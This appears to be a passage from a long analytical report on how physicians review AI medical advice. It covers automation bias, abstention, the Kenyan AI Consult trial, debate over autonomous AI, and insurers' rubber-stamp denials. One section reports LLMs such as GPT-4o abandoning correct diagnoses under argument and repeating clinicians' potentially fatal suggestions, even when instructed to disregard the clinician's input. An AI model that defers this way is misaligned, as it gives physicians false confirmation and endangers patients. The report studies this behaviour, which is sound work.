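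| When the physician and the LLM disagreed | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right: physician adopted its answer | 34% | 77% |
| LLM wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Suppose the LLM is right in a share *p* of these disagreements. Citations then correct an extra 0.43 × *p* of the answers and turn an extra 0.57 × (1 − *p*) from right to wrong, so they help on balance if *p* is above 57%. An accurate LLM could easily meet that condition, but the physicians would then be catching only about a third of its remaining errors. The study compared advice that happened to have citations with advice that did not, so the questions may also have differed in other ways.

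These results weaken the assumption behind the FDA's fourth criterion, that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on the software. An accurate citation can still come from the wrong branch or an old edition of a guideline. Sánchez distinguishes explanations written after the fact, which mainly persuade, from information whose source a reader can trace. The date beside the apixaban patient's weight is traceable information. It does not justify the dose, but it gives the reviewer a reason to weigh her again.

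### A traffic light from three other models

Software can warn the physician when the advice is likely to be wrong, instead of explaining the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The other half first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and then saw an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each case. The score was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

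Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, partly because the warnings varied from case to case, while a general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a physician decide which recommendation to doubt.

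The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. It also used errors that researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's answers, which other strong models may detect more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself. The light would also stay green if all the models had learned the same outdated recommendation or used the same outdated patient weight.

A green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light, because it would reassure a physician who might otherwise have checked. Before using such a system, a hospital would want to know how often wrong recommendations get a green light and how often sound ones get a red one. If sound advice often gets a red light, physicians may start overriding the advice or learn to ignore the colour.

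### Letting the AI abstain

An AI could also withhold its predictions in cases it identifies as doubtful. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and real cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, and chose treatments. They first worked without AI. Some then saw all of a model's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were usually wrong.

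The table covers only those usually wrong predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient did not have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Abstaining restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kinds of mistakes clinicians made. The rate of missed conditions rose from 39% with no AI to 46% when the AI abstained, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant. Patients who needed antibiotics, diuretics or steroids were less likely to get them.

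When the AI abstained, clinicians may have assumed that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by having participants confirm that they understood what abstaining meant. The survey also asked for a separate judgement on every condition, but this reminder to consider each one was apparently not enough. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones. Clinicians rated cases as harder when the AI abstained.

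Abstaining could be a good choice for treatments such as chemotherapy, where unnecessary treatment is the greater danger, but a bad one for treatments such as antibiotics for sepsis, where delay can be fatal.

The experiment also favored the AI, because the researchers knew the right answers and mostly hid wrong predictions. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong, and in the Boston clinic study AMIE's confidence did not predict its accuracy. Such a system would hide some good advice and show some bad advice, and clinicians might trust the bad advice more because the AI had not abstained.

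### When the reviewer steers the AI

Physicians can also influence the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight LLMs in 21 configurations. Each model first analysed the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

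When the models were given an expert's list, their answers moved closer to the expert's. The share of runs in which a model named at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis also appeared in more of the answers, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, but the expert's list contained it, so the models may have copied it.

Lopez and colleagues then gave the models a misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis and included next steps that could harm the patient. On average, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often than when the models worked alone, but the drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Of the next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

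A physician reading such an answer would see a second opinion that supports the plan, when the AI has only repeated the plan. Everett and colleagues found the same pattern in their trial. In a sample of cases where the AI had seen the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the physician had not answered first. The AI did this even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's input.

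If GPT-4o comes to agree with a physician after an argument, that is almost no evidence that the physician is right. Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. Suppose a physician and GPT-4o disagree, and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to the physician's answer, the chance that the physician is right rises from 50% to 100 / (100 + 97), or about 51%.

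The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their answers less often. They switched after a correct argument about 27% of the time and after a wrong one about 6% of the time. If one of them switches, the chance that the physician is right rises to about 80%. But these models also usually kept a wrong diagnosis when given the right one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, so a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

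Telling the three models tested that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses. It also made the models repeat fewer harmful steps, though it did not reliably reduce the most dangerous ones in GPT-5. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better against the most dangerous steps. With this method, the models repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, and kept about 73% of the helpful ones.

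A simpler precaution is to have the AI answer before it receives the physician's opinion. The physician can still decide first by recording a treatment, after which the AI makes its recommendation without access to that choice and the software shows both. In Everett's trial, by contrast, physicians who decided first had to paste their answers into the AI.

It is harder to keep the AI's answer independent of other clinicians' opinions when the AI reads the patient's record. Lopez and colleagues tested reasoning supplied directly with the case, but a diagnosis in an old note could plausibly steer a model in the same way. If a colleague wrote "pneumonia" on Monday and the AI, having read that note, recommends antibiotics for pneumonia on Tuesday, the reviewer may count the same opinion twice.

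## When reviewers reject sound advice

Reviewers also sometimes replace a sound recommendation with a worse one. These false overrides matter more as AI systems improve. The table shows the number of overrides per 1,000 recommendations for the illustrative reviewer from earlier, who catches 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 4% of sound ones.

| AI error rate | Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that spoil sound advice | Share of overrides that are mistakes |
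|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 32 | 21% |
| 5% | 30 | 38 | 56% |
| 1% | 6 | 40 | 87% |

At a 1% error rate, nearly nine in ten overrides are mistakes, although each may seem as well founded to the reviewer as before.

### A thousand red alerts in Kenya

The best evidence from routine care comes from AI Consult, a tool in the electronic records of Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, instead of a doctor. As the officer fills in the symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4o) checks the entries and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light means a critical concern. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can then ignore the advice.

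In the usual arrangement, a physician reviews the AI's preliminary plan, and a hurried physician will tend to approve it. With AI Consult, the officer writes the plan, the AI criticises it, and the officer decides whether the criticism is right. A hurried officer will tend to keep their own plan, so they are more likely to reject sound advice than to accept bad advice.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. It ran from April to July 2025. A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice as follows:

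| Panel's judgement of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The advice was therefore sound in 91.8% of cases. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

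The 71.6% covers all 1,000 decisions, including decisions to follow the advice, so it is not the share of refusals that were wrong. The officers ignored only 232 alerts completely, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions were in cases where they followed at least part of the advice. The panel probably thought many of these officers should have followed the rest too.

These figures also imply that officers completely ignored roughly 16% to 25% of the sound alerts. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so even if officers ignored all of those, they must also have ignored 150 of the 918 sound ones. This range excludes sound alerts that officers partly followed. Not every ignored alert led to worse treatment, however. For example, Penda had set the tool to show red when vital signs were missing, and an officer who skipped a temperature reading may still have prescribed the right drug.

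### Better plans, but no clear effect on recovery

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel rated the AI-assisted officers' records higher. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 71% higher for treatment plans and higher by a similar amount for diagnoses.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but this one could be due to chance.

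The raw percentages slightly favour treatment without AI, while the adjusted ratio favours treatment with it, probably in part because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with AI Consult, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. If treatment happened to fail more often at clinics with many AI-assisted officers, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted analysis allows for such differences, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. The best overall estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

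An earlier study of the same tool reported more encouraging results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

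Both results can be true, because errors in the record are much more common than treatment failures. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. If that was a 13% reduction, clinicians without the tool must have made a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits. Yet treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of what the raters counted as errors evidently did not lead to failure within two weeks, perhaps because the errors were small or because many common infections clear up on their own.

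The trial was also too small to detect the benefit the earlier study suggests. If 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need roughly 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more to account for patients sharing the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues had 9,347 patients in their main analysis and had planned to detect a halving of the failure rate. A 13% reduction is well within their confidence interval.

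Even the earlier study did not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement in the records may also reflect better notes rather than better care, since the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into them. In the trial, officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, only slightly less than the 79% for officers without it.

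The trial can't show whether patients would have done better if officers had followed more of the advice, because it didn't randomly assign officers to follow the alerts, and officers may have ignored the ones that mattered least. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than elsewhere. The panel attributed no serious adverse event to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

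### Advice that comes too late

Clinicians also reject good advice for reasons other than distrust. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers saw many cases in which the advice was correct and useful but the clinician did not act on it.

Penda then considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes an entry. A hospital whose physicians reject sound advice could therefore look at when the advice appears before concluding that they distrust AI.

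Encouragement may also help. Korom and colleagues report that the tool's effect grew once Penda began actively promoting its use, but the later trial added no incentives. During the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. They may have learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI flagged them.

### Nine physicians and a higher-scoring AI

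Bergamaschi and colleagues, the Google team that built test cases from BMJ Best Practice, also studied how physicians use an AI's advice. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the cases, one physician per case. After submitting each plan, the physician saw a recommendation that Gemini 3 Flash had produced by searching the web and merging four drafts, and could then revise the plan. The team's automated grader scored the plans before and after this step for guideline adherence.

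| Cases | Physician alone | Physician after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care (95) | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency and general hospital care (52) | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care (53) | 30% | 60% |
| All 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

The revisions moved 51 plans (25.5%) into a better category and six (3.0%) into a worse one. By that measure, the physicians used the advice very well. But the same grader rated 81.5% of the AI's own plans adherent, 11.5 percentage points above the rate for the plans the physicians revised after seeing its advice.

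The AI's plan adhered to the guidelines in 163 cases, and the physician's final plan did in 140. So in at least 23 cases, or 14% of those where the AI's plan was adherent, the physician ended up with a plan that was not. The true share is higher, because in some other cases the physician reached an adherent plan when the AI had not.

In one of those improvements, review worked as intended. A 45-year-old woman had clear signs of an underactive thyroid but no blood results yet. The AI recommended starting thyroid hormone at once, but the guidance says to wait until tests confirm the diagnosis. The physician rejected that advice but added a blood test that the AI had suggested and the physician's first plan had not listed. The physician's first plan and the AI's plan each had a minor deviation from the guidance, and the revised plan had none.

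Five of the six downgrades were in primary care cases, where physicians also left their plans unchanged most often (22% of the time, compared with 7.5% in specialist cases). It makes sense for physicians to trust their own judgement more in familiar cases. They also have less to gain from advice in these cases, so careless revisions cancel out a larger share of the benefit.

The 11.5-point gap does not directly measure how physicians review an AI's draft, because these physicians began with their own plans and would have had to add whatever was missing. If they had started from the AI's plan, they might have kept more of it. The study also had no group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

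The grader could also make the gap look larger than it is, because its scoring favours long plans and busy physicians write short ones. Google had calibrated it on AI-written plans and had not validated it on physicians' plans. More than half of the cases needed hospital or specialist care that these physicians don't normally provide.

### The same accuracy from a less familiar source

A physician may reject a recommendation because the plan looks wrong, or because an AI produced it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, isolated the second reason. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance that each of six invented patients had a urinary tract infection. The physicians then saw a positive or negative result and estimated again. The researchers told some physicians, chosen at random, that the result came from a dipstick, a common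 urine test, and told others that it came from an AI tool that predicts the laboratory result from the patient's records.

The dipstick and the AI were described as equally accurate, each detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one. Dipstick results changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and AI results changed them by 41% less. In the AI group, 34% of physicians barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

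Bayes' rule gives how much the result should change the estimated chance of infection. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third. If the chance of infection starts at 50%, it should rise to 67% after a positive result and fall to 25% after a negative one. For a patient who starts at 50%, the table applies the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated.

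| | Chance of infection after a positive result | Chance of infection after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians given a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians given an AI result | 65% | 35% |

The physicians responded almost correctly to the dipstick. They gave positive AI results nearly the right weight but negative ones only about half the weight they deserved. After a negative result, physicians who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick, so more patients would take antibiotics they did not need.

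Some caution about the AI was reasonable, because the tool was hypothetical and the physicians had only the researchers' word for its accuracy. But general caution would have weakened their response to every result. Among physicians who used the AI, only negative results had too little influence, while positive results had as much as positive dipsticks. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians learn during training that a negative dipstick helps to rule out infection, but have no such rule for a new AI tool. If so, stating the tool's accuracy is not enough. The screen could also explain what each result means, for example that a negative result cuts the odds of infection to a third of what they were.

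Physicians who ignored the AI often expressed a general distrust of it or said they could not see how it worked. They tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but they were not noticeably older or less familiar with generative AI than the others, and their records showed no sign of worse prescribing. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual clinicians responsible. American physicians might respond differently, since jurors may be harsher on a clinician who disagreed with an AI that was right.

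Averages can hide two groups of reviewers who need opposite kinds of help. If a third of a hospital's physicians ignore the AI and the rest follow it too readily, a campaign to build trust could help the first group but make the second rely on the AI even more. This may also be why research finds both automation bias and its opposite, sometimes in the same experiment. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

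The Danish physicians also gave some information too much weight. In a second round, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick redundant. These physicians responded as strongly as those who believed the two results were independent. In comparable cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick almost doubled the rate of antibiotic prescribing.

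Huang and colleagues see two ways to avoid this double counting. The AI could combine everything into one recommendation without showing the parts, or it could report only what the physician does not already know. The first option would make the recommendation harder to check and would fit badly with the FDA's expectation that physicians can review its basis for themselves.

### Would the AI do better alone?

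If reviewers reject enough good advice, an accurate AI might do better without them. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors made this argument in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They predict that in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, AI alone will provide better care than physicians, whether or not those physicians use AI. They expect that people who try to correct the AI will tend to make its performance worse.

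The essay relies partly on the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues described earlier, in which adding a person to a stronger AI made the results worse. At least 20 of the survey's 106 experiments were in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The review is weaker support because it doesn't show that physicians made the results worse.

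In three studies of written cases (Everett and colleagues' trial, the nine-physician study and the NOHARM study), physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but AI alone often scored higher still. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses also made them worse more often than better. All of these studies support giving physicians AI, but they also raise the question of whether physicians improve on the results of AI alone.

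Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which physicians who rely on AI lose some of their own ability. They would then catch a smaller share of the AI's errors over time, so review could become less useful even if the AI stopped improving.

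In the studies above, physicians and clinical officers failed to use between about 14% and 25% of the AI's sound advice. By the break-even condition, a reviewer with a false override rate of 15% and a catch rate of 60% reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. The best model in the BMJ benchmark was wrong in about 9% of cases when it could choose its own excerpts from the guidance. This reviewer would raise that to about 17%. With the same catch rate, the reviewer would reduce errors only if the false override rate were below 5.7%.

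These numbers are only a warning, because they come from different settings and most do not involve a physician approving an AI's draft. The officers in Kenya were defending their own plans, and a physician who starts from the AI's plan may override it less often. False override rates could also fall as physicians learn that a particular system is reliable.

### Being better than the reviewer is not enough

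Emanuel and colleagues treat review as harmful once AI surpasses physicians. The break-even formula doesn't support this as a general rule, because the effect of review depends on whether reviewers can tell the AI's wrong recommendations from its right ones. A physician who makes more mistakes than the AI overall may still be able to do that.

An AI might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, while two physicians working alone would each be wrong in 200. Suppose each physician overrides the AI 100 times. The first recognises many of its mistakes, so 60 overrides correct an error and 40 replace sound advice with an error, and the total falls from 100 errors to 80. The second overrides at random, so about 10 overrides correct an error and 90 introduce one, and the total rises to 180. Only the second physician should stop reviewing the AI, even though the AI makes fewer errors than either physician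 would alone.

The experiments suggest that many reviewers resemble the second physician more than hospitals would like, but they don't show that this is inevitable. The physician in the thyroid case recognised the AI's mistake despite having made an equally severe error.

### What written cases leave out

The AMA, which represents American physicians, rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many patients would probably share his reluctance, but that does not show that review improves their treatment.

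A stronger objection to the evidence is that most studies comparing physicians with AI use simulated cases, as *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) points out and Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. In a written case, the physician and the AI have the same facts, and everything they need is on the page. This removes one of the best reasons for having a reviewer. The physician who weighed the 82-year-old woman at 58 kg knew something the AI did not. No one can weigh a patient in a written case, so such a study could not include that override, though it would count the physician's others.

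The essay's comparison with chess has the same weakness. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers, according to Medical Economics. But chess players can see the whole board, while a clinician may have to ask a patient whether they have stopped taking their tablets.

Physicians may also make plans more practical and less expensive, which adherence scores mostly ignore. As described earlier, LLMs recommended tests and referrals costing about three times as much as the treating physicians' choices, and raters found physicians' plans more practical than AMIE's. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that physicians spread tests over several visits and hold back those unlikely to help, while an LLM faces no penalty for listing them all. A physician who deletes a low-value scan could therefore lose marks for a sensible decision, so some apparent false overrides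 are probably good care.

This defence applies to unnecessary tests but not to a first-line drug that the physician leaves out, and it assumes that the physician removes the right tests. A hospital could also instruct the AI to consider cost, which would weaken the argument for having a physician do it.

AI systems may also give no recommendation in some cases. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reports that in the virtual urgent care study described earlier, the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, even though the complaints were simple. This supports keeping physicians available to treat those patients, but not having them check the other 79% of cases.

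In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that doing a medical task better does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which treatment plans improved without a clear reduction in treatment failures. This result is a good reason to doubt predictions based on test scores. However, the trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it can't show how the AI would have done alone. Ranji's objection applies equally to human review, because a physician's corrections can also improve a plan without helping the patient.

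Some evidence from real patients favours letting AI act in narrow tasks. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin adjustment suits an AI because patients can measure their blood sugar at home and the next reading shows whether the dose was right. But the trial compared the AI with usual care, not with the same AI under a physician's review.

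Both sides also have interests in the outcome. The AMA represents physicians, whose role is in question. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, runs the AI health company Curai Health, and his co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

Until someone compares AI alone with AI plus human review in real patients, a hospital could at least treat overrides differently depending on the physician's reason. A physician who has learned something the AI did not know, such as an updated weight or the patient's refusal of a drug, has a strong reason to override. The reason is weaker when the physician has the same facts as the AI but prefers another treatment, especially if the AI has been more accurate in similar cases. Asking for a second opinion before overrides based on preference could prevent some false overrides without discouraging physicians from acting on what they learn from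 the patient.

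## Fitting review to the reviewers' time

A second opinion and each of the seven steps in a full review take time. If an AI produces 400 treatment recommendations a day and a physician needs two minutes to review each one, the reviews take 13.3 hours. A physician who has six hours for review can spend 54 seconds on each recommendation.

Hard cases leave less than that average for the others. If 20 of the 400 need six minutes each, they take two hours, leaving 38 seconds for each of the remaining 380. In that time a reviewer might notice that the apixaban patient's weight was recorded 14 months ago, but would hardly have time to arrange for someone to weigh her.

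A physician who insists on spending two minutes on each recommendation will finish 180 and leave 220 for the next day, when another 400 arrive. After five days, 1,100 patients are waiting. Three such physicians could keep up. A hospital that can't spare them has to accept slower treatment, quicker reviews or fewer reviews. If nobody makes that choice, the reviews will probably get quicker, because everyone can see the queue but almost nobody notices the errors that reviewers miss.

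### How approval becomes a habit

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a physician who approves all 400 in a day without reading them is right 380 times. The 20 mistakes are discovered later, often in another clinic, or not at all. A careful review takes several minutes and usually ends in approval anyway, so the physician has little reason to keep doing it.

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades with drug-safety alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many alerts concern trivial risks, so a high override rate can be reasonable, but a clinician who dismisses dozens of unimportant alerts may dismiss an important one too. A clinician who clicks through an AI's preliminary decision in the same way approves it.

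Volume may not be the whole cause. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in 2017 and found that they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, but a heavier workload by itself had no detectable effect. In the Kenyan trial, 92% of the red alerts were sound, and the clinical officers completely ignored only 23% of the red alerts. Removing worthless items from the queue may therefore help more than shortening it. That is harder with preliminary decisions, because most are sound recommendations that look much like the last one.

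### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurers offer an extreme example. When an American insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds, many states require one of its doctors to review the claim. If software proposes the refusal, the doctor is reviewing the software's preliminary decision.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PXDX is a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers them acceptable. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

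According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 at two minutes per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 4,000 hours at two minutes each.

Cigna had a financial reason to skip the review. Former executives said that a denial processed the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. PXDX made denying them cheap. In 2014 the company estimated that by adding one nerve test to the list, it would deny more than 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Under the cost rule described earlier, skipping a review can make sense when it costs more than the mistake. But someone then has to choose what happens to claims that aren't reviewed, and Cigna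 switched from paying them to denying them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from getting care. A former executive disputed that the system was meant to speed up payment, saying that Cigna had been paying all these claims before.

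In one case, Cigna denied coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although only such a test could have found one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the record and found the test justified. The second doctor had considered the case individually and still followed the list, so more review time would not have been enough.

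Appeals are a poor substitute for review. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica later reported on appeals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the traditional public insurance for older Americans. Members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure and won about 80% of those appeals, so Cigna or an outside body reversed about 16% of all refusals. The share that deserved reversal could be much higher, because most patients did not appeal, though those with weak cases may have been the least likely to do so. Nobody has established how many of the 300,000 PXDX denials were wrong.

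### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Two Cigna members sued in California, where insurers must investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that PXDX fails this standard.

Another lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth relied on the estimates to stop paying for care too early. It also alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal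 judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract to proceed.

The 90% is not the algorithm's error rate, for the same reason that Cigna's 80% is not. For anyone designing a review, a more useful allegation, reported by STAT in 2023, is that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. Under such a target, a reviewer who departs from the algorithm often enough is failing at the job, however much time they have for each case.

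California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's own clinical history and the treating clinician's recommendation. According to Artificer Health's blog article *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, Washington, Texas and Arizona also forbid AI from refusing care on its own.

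Requiring only a human signature would have permitted what Cigna's former doctors described. California's rule is stricter because reviewers must consider the clinical history, which they can't do without opening the file. But it sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds might be hard to challenge. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review addresses this more directly by excluding clinicians whose workload doesn't allow a proper judgement.

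### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Patients in six states now need advance approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine. Technology companies use AI to help assess the requests. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

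Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. Limiting the requirement to denials saves time and protects patients from the error that could hurt them most, but it lets some wasteful treatment through.

In the early months, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sent letters confronting four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs and missing paperwork. On 6 February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according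 to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, the company in Arizona, said its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. Much of the delay seems to have come from unfinished software rather than slow clinicians, but patients' requests still waited or went through unexamined, as in any overloaded review.

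The companies also earn a share of the spending they prevent, though they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this encourages them to decide correctly the first time, and says it will cut the pay of companies with deficient denials or remove them. EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could make it up with about 11% more denials that survive appeal, if each denial saved the same amount.

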